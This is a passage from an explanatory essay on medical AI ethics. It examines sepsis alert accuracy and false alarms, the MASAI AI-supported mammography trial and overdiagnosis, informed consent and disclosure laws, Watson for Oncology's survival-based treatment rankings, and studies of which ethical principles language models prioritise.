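Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible statistical method, and each hospital can train it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When they counted only predictions made before a doctor's first relevant order, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order,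 depending on the site.

The new version still raises many false alarms. With thresholds set to catch 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would check four to eight patients for each case. To catch sepsis due within 12 hours, a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 separate alerts per case, because the model keeps scoring the same patients. The threshold needed to reach 60 per cent also varied from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another site's setting could miss many cases or raise too many alerts.

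Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how a hospital can find this out safely. They trained the new version on records from their own hospitals in Massachusetts, then ran it on 198,494 encounters without showing clinicians the scores. At one threshold it caught 82 per cent of cases, and clinicians would have had to check about nine patients for each case caught. Its AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test, but there was no similar drop when they excluded predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. The new version may therefore still depend somewhat on doctors already suspecting sepsis.

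By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues found that the new version performed better at every site and every threshold. All four sites had first trained it on their own data, so switching takes some work, but that work alone doesn't justify keeping the old version.

### What false alarms cost

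A sepsis alarm, like the falls alarm, can be accurate without benefiting anyone. In *AI ethics for the everyday intensivist*, Tan, Modra and Hensman (2025) argue on grounds of beneficence that hospitals should scrutinise AI like any other clinical tool. They cite a sepsis algorithm that several health services adopted before it had undergone robust external testing.

Non-maleficence requires a hospital to count the harm done by false alarms. Some patients may receive unnecessary antibiotics, which can cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria. Others lose a nurse's attention while the nurse checks somebody else. If each check took ten minutes, the 6,971 alerts in the 2021 study would take about 1,160 hours of staff time, or a little over six hours for each of the 183 patients whose treatment was late.

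Six hours would be a reasonable price for preventing a death. It would be a poor one if the patient's treatment began no sooner, and the hospitals that adopted the model early did not know which they were getting. (Whether a patient's consent could excuse the use of an unproven tool is a separate question.)

The calculation also assumes that staff check every alert, but people who receive many false alarms begin to ignore all alerts (alert fatigue). Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. Each false alarm makes the next correct one less likely to help, which is a reason to count false alarms as harmful even when the patient concerned comes to no harm.

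### Evidence that sepsis alarms help patients

Researchers have tested a few sepsis systems by measuring patient outcomes. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University with nurses and intensive-care doctors, is one of the best known. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises a study of TREWS that included 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

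The study compared prompt responses with slower or absent ones, so it does not show what would have happened without the system. It also did not assign the responses at random. Clinicians may have responded sooner to patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise, or on wards that were better staffed, and those patients might have done better anyway.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) evaluated COMPOSER, a system that makes no prediction when a patient's data differ too much from its training data. The researchers introduced it in two emergency departments in San Diego and compared 705 days before with 145 days after, covering 6,217 patients with sepsis. Nurses each received fewer than two alerts per month, and in over half of cases said they would notify a doctor immediately. In-hospital mortality was 9.5 per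 cent, compared with the 11.4 per cent that a statistical model predicted without the system, a difference the researchers estimated at 22 lives.

More than half of that difference depends on the statistical model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen being correct. Actual mortality fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3 per cent before the change. The improvement was significant at only one of the two hospitals. The researchers also did not examine how the alerts affected patients without sepsis, so the study leaves the question of non-maleficence largely open.

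Epic's model has some evidence of this kind too. Boussina and colleagues mention a small, single-centre randomised study in which patients whose clinicians received the alerts had more days alive and out of hospital over four weeks. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that these patients also received antibiotics sooner. An alarm with mediocre accuracy may therefore help in a department that organises its response well, though one small study is a weak basis for using it in hundreds of hospitals.

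A recent preprint, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, reports a much larger effect. After one health system made Epic's scores visible to clinicians, 1.21 per cent of all inpatients died, compared with an expected 1.82 per cent. Antibiotic use was also lower than expected, which is some reassurance that the scores did not lead to overtreatment.

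But that is a one-third reduction in deaths from all causes. If about a third of the patients who died there had sepsis, as in the country generally, the alarm would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths. More likely, something else changed too. The study compared about fourteen months before the alarm was introduced with four months after, and sepsis was less common in the later period.

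Randomised trials avoid most of these problems, but few exist. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of 11 studies in emergency care, found only three that measured results in actual use. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68 per cent of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had the alarm, compared with about 60 per cent under usual care. Faster treatment is encouraging, but it does not itself show that more patients survive. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the revised Epic model reduces deaths, and they call for research that does.

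### When a doctor may disregard an alert

Hospitals usually leave staff free to ignore alerts, even if they ignore most of them. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024), an essay from the University of Tübingen, discusses the purpose of that freedom. It covers doctors' professional judgement about treatment, not their right to refuse on grounds of conscience to take part in procedures such as abortion.

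The purpose of medicine is to promote the patient's health and well-being while respecting the patient's own choices. General rules cannot cover every patient, so doctors need discretion to depart from them. That discretion is therefore only a means to the patient's good. A patient may refuse treatment for a bad reason or for none, because it is her life, but a doctor has no comparable right to be arbitrary. A hospital may limit a doctor's discretion if something else serves patients better.

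For now, the essay argues, doctors still need this discretion because AI systems have biases and draw false conclusions. It gives three conditions for exercising it properly, and the first Epic model shows why each matters:

- **Information.** The doctor must know enough about the system to judge its advice. She need not understand every step of the calculation, but a doctor who knew only Epic's accuracy figures would have trusted the alarm too much.
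- **Competence.** She must be able to combine the advice with other evidence and with what the patient wants. With this alarm she would need to know that seven in eight flagged patients did not have sepsis, and that a patient without an alert was hardly safer than average.
- **Voluntariness.** She must be free to depart from the advice for good reason. A hospital can remove that freedom without forbidding anything, if it leaves her no time to review alerts or if she fears a lawsuit whenever she overrides one.

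By this standard, clinicians were often right to disregard the original alarm. But the essay is about the doctor's duty to one patient at a time and largely sets aside the fair use of scarce resources. A nurse who leaves an alert unanswered to help someone in the next bed who cannot breathe is still serving a patient. The case for discretion on a busy ward has to include such choices, which a score for a single patient does not account for.

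The harder case is a system that outperforms clinicians. The essay accepts that a doctor has no right to ignore such a system, though she may depart from its advice if she has reasons to think it wrong for a particular patient. Whether this helps patients depends on how good her reasons are. Suppose the system makes the right decision for 90 of 100 patients. A doctor who overrides it for 20 of them, correcting 8 mistakes but reversing 12 correct decisions, leaves 86 patients with the right decision, 4 fewer than if she had always followed the system. Another doctor overrides it for 6 patients, correcting 5 mistakes and introducing 1, which raises the total to 94.

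A system's better average performance therefore does not settle whether doctors should be free to override it. Hospitals would have to record overrides and their results, and could then limit overrides to the kinds of case in which doctors do better than the system. A doctor may know, for instance, that a patient is dying and has chosen comfort over further treatment. The doctor would then be right not to treat sepsis, even if the alarm had correctly detected it. The San Diego researchers excluded 123 such patients from their study.

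## AI that reads scans, and whether patients must be told

Unlike the sepsis alarm, AI for reading mammograms has been tested in a large randomised trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which enrolled more than 100,000 women in Sweden. The results were good, so the harder ethical question concerns autonomy. The software analyses the X-ray after it is taken, so the woman doesn't notice its use. Ethicists and lawyers disagree about whether the clinic must tell her about it, and a further question is whether she may refuse it.

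### How the trial sorted mammograms

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, because one may miss a cancer that the other would catch. But breast radiologists are scarce, and they find no cancer in about 995 of every 1,000 women they check.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial used a commercial system, Transpara, to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. The system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7 per cent of the total. On mammograms that scored 8 or more, the system also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were instructed to switch on only after reading the image. In the comparison group, two radiologists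 read every mammogram without AI.

Four sites took part between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each woman to a group after her X-ray. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did because they could see the scores.

Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for further tests. They had instructions to recall women whose scores from the system were in the top 1 per cent, unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 39 per cent of them. Overriding the system's strongest warnings this often probably helped to keep false alarms down.

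### What it found

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers while doing 44 per cent fewer readings. The trial's designers meant the AI's scores to influence the radiologists, who look harder at a mammogram when they know its score is high and are less likely to recall a woman over a harmless shadow when they know it is low. The AI's marks also draw attention to spots that a tired reader might miss.

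The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening round. They tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 12 per cent fewer of them in the AI group. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced them. News reports such as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless presented the difference as a reduction that AI had caused.

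The researchers had set out to show only that AI-supported reading was not more than 20 per cent worse, and the result met that standard narrowly. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), though the researchers present these figures only as descriptive. On beneficence, the trial gives good evidence that one radiologist with AI can safely replace two for most women, but weaker evidence that fewer women will later develop a cancer that screening missed.

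### Overdiagnosis

Screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused symptoms. This is called overdiagnosis, and it harms the woman, who may have surgery or radiotherapy she doesn't need. An AI system that finds more cancers may find more of these too.

Over the whole period, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the comparison group, although random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number. The AI group had 76 more cancers diagnosed at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards, a net difference of 65. Some of this difference probably comes from cancers that women in the comparison group also have and will learn about at a later screening. Some may come from overdiagnosis, and two years of follow-up is too short to tell how much each contributes.

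The same doubt affects the trial's figure for sensitivity, because an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a correct detection. If all 65 were overdiagnosed, which is an extreme assumption, removing them would lower the AI group's sensitivity from 80.5 to 76.9 per cent, still slightly above the comparison group's 73.8 per cent.

After the trial's interim results in 2023, one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that fears of overdiagnosis would lessen if both groups had a similar mix of cancer grades and subtypes. The later figures are only partly reassuring. Among cancers still confined to the milk ducts, the AI group had no more low-grade cases, which are the least likely to become dangerous. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, which generally grows the slowest.

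An expert panel takes a more favourable view in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the panel thinks suggests real benefit. Early detection would produce this pattern, but so could overdiagnosis. A drop in large cancers would be better evidence. The AI group had 82 cancers larger than 20 millimetres, including those found after screening, and the comparison group had 96. The difference favours the AI group but is small enough to be chance, and the next screening rounds should be more informative.

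The trial also covered only one country, one make of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists. It did not record ethnicity, although up to 35 per cent of the women invited came from an immigrant background, so its results cannot show whether the system is just in the sense of working equally well for everyone. The software has changed since then. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the trial's version with a newer one on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent, but did no better on interval cancers. A clinic that installs the newer version may get a better tool than the one in the trial, but it will need to check whether it has.

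### Informed consent and the reasonable patient

Informed consent is a patient's free agreement to treatment after a doctor has explained the options, with their risks and benefits. It is the usual way of respecting autonomy. The hard part is deciding how much the doctor must explain.

The leading American case is *Canterbury v. Spence*. In 1959 a surgeon in Washington operated on the back of nineteen-year-old Jerry Canterbury without warning him of a risk of paralysis of about 1 per cent. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the next day and within hours was paralysed from the waist down. Courts had generally judged such cases by what doctors customarily told their patients. In 1972 a federal appeals court held that the standard should instead be based on the patient's needs. Doctors must disclose "material" information, meaning whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would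 probably consider significant in deciding whether to have the treatment. Some states have adopted this standard, and others still go by professional custom.

To win damages over an undisclosed risk, a patient must prove that the risk came about and that a reasonable person would probably have declined the treatment if warned. A woman whose clinic never mentioned using AI in her cancer screening would find both hard to prove, since AI made her cancer more likely to be found and hardly anyone would have skipped screening to avoid it. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics (2025) that current doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure of AI in most cases. She makes exceptions for when a patient asks directly and when the AI system's role is material to a decision about surgery or treatment.

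### Three views of what the clinic owes

In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, Rodriguez (2026) argues that the use of AI in a clinical judgement is itself a material fact. Courts already think it matters to a patient's autonomy if another surgeon takes over, a trainee joins in, or the hospital sends a scan elsewhere to be read. Rodriguez thinks the same reasoning applies when software shapes a diagnosis. The note proposes an Algorithmic Disclosure Rule, which would require clinicians to acknowledge AI when it is more than a background tool and has a meaningful role in diagnosis or treatment. They would not have to explain how the system works, let the patient veto it or offer care without it.

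MASAI shows how hard that line is to draw. The software may have its biggest effect on the care of women with low scores, because they lose a second reader. This effect is less visible than the help it gives by marking suspicious spots, since it leaves these women's mammograms unmarked. A sensible version of the rule would have to cover them too.

The opposing view is that AI is one more background tool that patients need not be told about. Stanford Law School's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) quotes the health law scholar Michelle Mello and her colleagues, who point out that doctors do not usually discuss software that reads heart tracings or simple risk calculators, though these also affect treatment. Women also don't normally learn which radiologists read their mammograms, or how good those radiologists are. Some who hold this view add that once AI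 is standard practice, patients consent to it implicitly. Bioethics Today's *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning* replies that AI became standard partly because hospitals used it without telling anyone, so the fact that it is standard can't justify not telling patients.

A graded approach lies between these positions. One of its proponents, quoted by Kusterbeck, would require formal consent when AI makes decisions on its own or would significantly change a patient's treatment, and perhaps no notice when the patient's care doesn't change. What patients must be told also depends on the risk the tool introduces.

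The third view is concerned more with testing the tool than with telling patients about it. In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) observe that consent can make permissible what would otherwise be wrong, as when a surgeon cuts someone open. Hospitals may therefore be tempted to use consent to excuse a tool they have not tested properly. But patients cannot assess a tool's accuracy or fix its faults, and the forms they sign on arrival often give them no choice except to go elsewhere. "Informed consent cannot legitimize lax evidentiary standards," they write. A patient's signature does not establish whether a sepsis alert is safe, effective and fair, which is a matter of beneficence and justice.

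They argue that a hospital should ask which uses call for a patient's choice only after it has that evidence. A depression questionnaire delivered by a chatbot calls for one because people reasonably differ about whether they want it, while an alarm built into the hospital's records does not because it is part of how the hospital runs. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) goes further and rejects a duty to disclose altogether. It argues that many of the worries behind such a duty are about bad design or misuse, and that disclosure could help clinicians and developers avoid blame for both.

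Disclosure cannot replace testing, as both papers rightly say, but that is a weak reason to say nothing about a tool that has passed its tests. The trial also suggests that AI-supported reading is less like plumbing than the sepsis alert is, because it finds more cancers, and perhaps more that would never have done harm. Women may differ on whether finding every cancer is worth the risk of unnecessary surgery. Screening is offered to healthy people, who can decline it, and overdiagnosis is one of the main reasons to decline. If AI changes that risk, a reasonable woman would want to know, and telling her about the change would be more useful than telling her only that the clinic uses AI.

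Hospital and industry leaders were still debating whether to tell patients about the use of AI in September 2026. In *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?*, Bruce (2026) put the question to the chief health information officer of Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston; the chief executive of K Health, a health technology company; and a cardiologist at ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research.

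Members of the AI committee at UC San Diego Health debated a related question, whether to label messages to patients that AI had drafted and a doctor had edited, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* Doctors already used other shortcuts without mentioning them, and a label might worry patients. The committee chose to label the messages anyway, partly because patients might notice that a reply did not sound like their doctor.

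### What patients want

Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, in which 72 per cent said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care. The share was 81 per cent for analysing scans and 56 per cent for scheduling an appointment, according to eMarketer's *Patients want more say in how healthcare providers use AI*. In the same survey, 63 per cent wanted more control over how providers use AI in their care, and 21 per cent were comfortable with the control they had.

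Only 16 per cent of respondents said a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46 per cent did not know. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) compares this with an American Medical Association survey in which 81 per cent of doctors said they used AI in their practices. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the doctors' figure covers 17 kinds of use and includes 9 per cent who were not sure which ones their practices had adopted.

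Patients can want to be told that AI will help read their scans without wanting to refuse it. MASAI told women about the study in their invitation letters and text reminders, with a link to more detail, and let them opt out when they arrived. Of 106,106 women, 172 opted out, about one in 600. This is indirect evidence, because joining meant only an even chance of AI-supported reading and some women may not have read the letter. But it suggests that when a trusted programme explains its use of AI and keeps radiologists in charge, few people object strongly enough to opt out. Similarly, more than half of Americans in a Gallup poll were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment, but only if a clinician could review and override them, according to TechTarget's *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*.

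Disclosure may make patients a little less satisfied. GIANT Health's *Should health care providers tell patients they are using AI?* describes an experiment in which Duke University researchers showed more than 1,400 patients messages written by AI or by people, with or without a label saying which. Patients slightly preferred the AI's messages, but were slightly less satisfied when the label told them AI had written one. That is a poor reason to omit the label, because doing so would keep patients happy by withholding something they say they want to know.

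Surveys report majorities, but a rule about disclosure has to work for people who disagree. Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Perioperative Care*, held five focus groups with 30 people aged 65 or over around the German city of Ulm. The subject was a system that would advise surgical teams about older patients. Three attitudes emerged:

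- Trusting patients wanted no part in the decision to use AI, and claimed a right not to know about it.
- Proactive patients wanted an explanation, the chance to add their own data, and a right to demand AI.
- Sceptical patients, some of whom had experienced misdiagnosis, wanted a right to reject it.

Technical knowledge made no major difference to their views. The groups were small, and the organisers recruited partly through mailing lists for older people interested in education, so the study cannot show how common each attitude is. But it does suggest that a compulsory conversation about AI would suit some patients badly. A sentence in the invitation letter with a link to more information, as in MASAI, would suit all three groups better.

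Participants also pointed out that if two doctors consult the same system, a patient who asks for a second opinion may get the first one again. Disclosure could help, because she can avoid this only if she knows which system each doctor used.

### Which laws require disclosure

No general federal law in the United States requires clinics to tell patients about AI. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, does not regulate AI directly, as Fox News notes. However, 21 states enacted 33 laws on AI in health care in 2025, according to Manatt Health's count in Becker's Hospital Review, though many of these laws do not concern disclosure.

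Disclosure rules differ between states. Texas's SB 1188, which took effect in September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. A second Texas law, in effect since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI used in a health service or treatment, normally by the day the service begins. California's AB 3030, which took effect in January 2025, covers only clinical messages to patients written by generative AI, and exempts any that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. A Texas clinic that used Transpara would therefore have to tell its patients, but AB 3030 would not require a California clinic to do so.

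European rules leave a similar gap. *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence* (Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews international and EU documents on AI that reads medical images. EU law requires telling people when they are interacting with an AI system, but a woman having a mammogram interacts only with a radiographer. The documents only advise giving patients sufficient information. In Britain, doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. The radiologist Susan Shelmerdine told TechRound that this could be read to require disclosure and consent where AI might cause material harm, but that the rules could be clearer.

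### Whether a woman could refuse

A right to refuse AI would mean little if the clinic then turned the woman away. The obvious alternative is to have two radiologists read her scan without AI, but this would take up time they could spend on other patients. In the trial, AI-supported screening took about 1.15 readings per woman and the old method about 2.07, so each refusal would add roughly 0.92 of a reading. A programme that screens 100,000 women with AI support would need about 115,500 readings.

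| Share of women who refuse | Extra readings | Increase in workload |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (as in MASAI) | 180 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 9,200 | 8% |
| 50% | 46,000 | 40% |

If women refused AI as rarely as they opted out of the trial, a screening programme could honour every refusal with little effect on other patients. If 10 per cent refused, it would need some spare capacity. If half refused, radiologists would lose about half the time that AI had saved, and other women might wait longer for results. Judging by the trial, a woman who refuses also lowers her own chance of having a cancer found at screening by about 1 in 700, although some of the extra cancers found with AI might never have caused harm.

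A programme could therefore offer the choice and review it if refusals became common. Making people who refuse wait longer would protect everyone else, but it might be unfair. People who distrust the health system because it has treated them badly may be the most likely to refuse, and they would then get slower care as well.

Letting patients refuse AI also depends on keeping enough radiologists. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening. If they cut their staff to match the lighter workload, they may be unable to honour even a few refusals without delay. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, refusals would be easier to accommodate, since the same radiologist could read the scan with the software off.

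The proactive patients in Ulm would ask for the opposite, a right to demand AI. A clinic that has not bought the software can't grant that right to individual patients. But if later screening rounds confirm that AI-supported reading catches dangerous cancers earlier, women whose clinics still don't use it will have a complaint based on justice.

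## Treatment advice that has values built into it

Watson for Oncology was an IBM program that ranked treatments for individual cancer patients. Which treatment is best is only partly a question of fact, unlike whether AI helps radiologists find more cancers. Treatments that lengthen life often make it more unpleasant, and two patients who agree on all the medical facts can still choose differently. A program that ranks treatments has to weigh length of life against its quality, so the main ethical question is whether it does so in a way that respects the patient's autonomy.

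### How Watson ranked treatments

Watson extracted details from the patient's record, such as her age, test results, other illnesses and the type and stage of her cancer, and prompted the doctor to check them and add anything missing. It searched more than 300 medical journals and 200 textbooks, and oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it. The doctor then saw a list of treatments, with recommended ones in green, ones to consider in amber and ones not recommended in red. Watson ranked the options by disease-free survival, the length of time patients live without the cancer coming back. The doctor could also look up side effects such as vomiting and anaemia.

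McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argued that this design threatened shared decision-making, in which the doctor contributes medical knowledge, the patient contributes her values, and they choose together. The argument starts from the premise, common to most accounts of shared decision-making, that medical decisions depend on values as well as clinical information, so the best treatment for one patient may be wrong for another in the same clinical condition. Watson ranked treatments for every patient by one value, longer survival. It also did nothing to alert doctors and patients that the ranking depended on a value, so they might take it for the correct answer.

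McDougall describes the value built into Watson as maximising lifespan, which is not quite the same as maximising disease-free survival. A treatment can delay a cancer's return without making patients live longer, so Watson's ranking might not have suited even a patient who only wanted to live as long as possible.

McDougall argues that respect for autonomy requires the patient's values to determine the ranking of treatments. She rejects IBM's possible reply that these values still had a role because the doctor and patient discussed the list before choosing. In her view, asking patients to react to a finished list makes their values secondary, and a system that recommended only one treatment would be even worse.

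### How two patients can reverse a ranking

An example with invented figures shows what the ranking leaves out. Two treatments are available for the same cancer.

| | Months of life | Months with severe side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 24 | 10 |
| Treatment B | 18 | 2 |

Let *q* be the value of a month with severe side effects, as a fraction of a month without them. Treatment A then gives the equivalent of 14 + 10*q* good months, and treatment B gives 16 + 2*q*.

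Ruth has a grandchild on the way and would put up with a great deal for more time. Her *q* is 0.8, so A is worth 22 good months to her and B is worth 17.6. Martin watched his brother die after months of chemotherapy, and his *q* is 0.1. For him, A is worth 15 good months and B is worth 16.2. Ruth should have A and Martin should have B, although their cancers are identical.

Ranking treatments by length of life is the same as setting *q* at 1 for everyone, which puts A first. That ranking is right for Ruth, even though her own *q* is below 1. The two treatments are equally good when *q* is 0.25, so the ranking misleads only patients who value a bad month at less than a quarter of a good one. Martin is one of them, and he would not be able to tell from a green label on treatment A that the ranking is wrong for him.

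### Value-flexible design

McDougall proposes that medical AI should be "value-flexible", or able to rank treatments by the values of the patient using it. Designers already had a method called value-sensitive design, but mostly used it to build in values that a whole community shares. She wants systems that allow for disagreement, and points to a simulation made for a bitter urban planning dispute. Its designers let each group say what mattered most to it and judge the options accordingly, without favouring any side's values in advance.

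A value-flexible Watson could calculate the break-even point and ask Martin whether a month with severe side effects would be worth more or less to him than a quarter of a good month. He would not need to give an exact *q*, which few people could do. Watson would have to ask again later, since priorities can change as an illness progresses. McDougall raises that problem and leaves it open, along with the question of what the system should do when doctor and patient disagree.

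Such a system could improve on ordinary practice. McDougall cites research finding that few health professionals consistently try to involve patients in decisions, and even fewer adjust care to their preferences. Software that asked every patient about her goals would at least make a conversation about them more likely.

### Replies to McDougall

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* that the argument confuses AI with machine learning, overlooks how machine learning could use large datasets to personalise medicine, and fails to distinguish evidence-based advice from decision-making.

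The complaint about terminology makes little difference, because a printed table that ranked treatments by survival would raise the same problem. Better data from personalised medicine might show that treatment A would give Martin only 21 months of life, which would raise the break-even point from 0.25 to 0.625. But data about his tumour can't show how much he minds being ill, so personalised medicine can't settle the trade-off for him.

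Di Nucci's distinction between advice and decisions is the most serious of the three objections. Watson decided nothing, and an adviser who says which treatment gives the longest survival has not overruled anyone. That would be a good defence of a program that only reported each treatment's likely results, but it is weaker for one that marks a treatment green as recommended, because a recommendation already includes a judgement about what the patient should want.

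Another reply is that doctors have values too. An oncologist who always favours aggressive treatment also imposes a trade-off that the patient may not notice. Compared with that doctor, Watson might have increased Martin's freedom by showing him an alternative in amber that nobody would otherwise have mentioned. A ranking can start a discussion if the doctor shows it to the patient and explains the ranking criteria. However, a patient can ask her doctor why he prefers a treatment, and can see another doctor if she dislikes the answer.

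McDougall is therefore right that any ranking needs a value and that the value should be the patient's. But she probably asks too much in requiring that patients' values come before any list. An unranked list of treatments that shows months gained and months of side effects side by side would leave the choice with the patient just as well and be much easier to build.

### Testing whether language models notice ethical problems

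Anyone who read about Watson could learn what criterion it used to rank treatments. Nobody writes such a rule for a language model, so researchers have to infer its priorities from its answers. They have used several methods, and the results depend heavily on which one they choose.

*PRINCIPLISMQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models know the four principles and notice when they apply. Of its 3,648 questions, 2,182 are multiple-choice and come from medical ethics textbooks. The other 1,466 are open questions based on case discussions in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*, in which more than one course of action is defensible. In one case, a doctor could reasonably either discharge a patient or restrain him.

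For each open question, medical experts approved a list of points, usually four or five, that a good answer should cover. A second language model graded the answers, giving one mark for each point fully covered and half a mark for each partly covered. Its grades agreed with the average grade from three human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other.

The researchers tested 24 models or versions of models. OpenAI's o3 did best, answering 74.4 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly and earning 80.7 per cent of the marks on the open questions. The weakest, a small Google model called Gemma3-4B, scored 59.5 and 42.8 per cent. Additional medical training usually raised scores on the open questions. One larger Gemma model's open-question score rose from 40.1 to 64.3 per cent with this training, while its multiple-choice score fell by about one point.

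In Hong and colleagues' tests, the models' weakness in beneficence appears in the multiple-choice questions, where o3 scored 67 per cent for beneficence and 80 per cent for justice, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 45 and 80 per cent. On the open questions, o3 scored 82 per cent for beneficence, its highest mark for any principle, and most other models scored about the same on all four. These results seem to contradict the paper's conclusion that models have most trouble with beneficence "especially in Practice scenarios", its term for the open questions. The lower multiple-choice scores may have more to do with how textbooks ask about beneficence than with how models would treat patients.

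The test also cannot show which principle a model's advice favours. A model that recommends restraining a patient can get full marks if it first discusses the patient's freedom thoroughly.

### Working out a model's priorities from its decisions

In *What Does the AI Doctor Value?* (retitled *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* in the revised version), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) set out to measure what models do when principles conflict. They wrote 50 cases, each with two defensible options, and labelled whether each option promotes, violates or does not affect each principle. In one case, holding a psychiatric patient against his will promotes beneficence and non-maleficence but violates autonomy and justice.

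GPT-5.2 drafted the cases. Doctors reviewed 110 of them, rejected 60 and edited about half of the rest. In January 2026 the researchers gave the cases to 12 models, ten times each. They told each model that it was an experienced physician advising a patient and had to recommend one option. Twenty-five American doctors answered the same cases without seeing the labels.

The researchers then looked for the set of weights that best explained each participant's choices:

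log odds of choosing option 1 = *w*<sub>A</sub>*d*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>*d*<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>N</sub>*d*<sub>N</sub> + *w*<sub>J</sub>*d*<sub>J</sub>

Here *w* is the weight of a principle, and *d* is how much better option 1 serves it than option 2. An option scores +1 for promoting the principle, −1 for violating it and 0 otherwise, so *d* runs from −2 to 2. The researchers then converted the four weights into shares that add up to 100 per cent.

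The shares make differences look larger than they are in practice. The last column of the table shows how often, according to the equation, each participant would choose autonomy over beneficence when each option promotes one of the two principles and violates the other.

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Justice | Sides with autonomy over beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 doctors together | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 56% |
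| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 48% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% | 22% |

Doctors differed among themselves just as widely. The weight individual doctors gave autonomy ranged from 17 to 81 per cent, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option won more than 70 per cent of their votes. Eight of the 12 models were no further from the doctors' combined priorities than an individual doctor might be. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) were further from them than 95 per cent of doctors, and all four gave autonomy much less weight.

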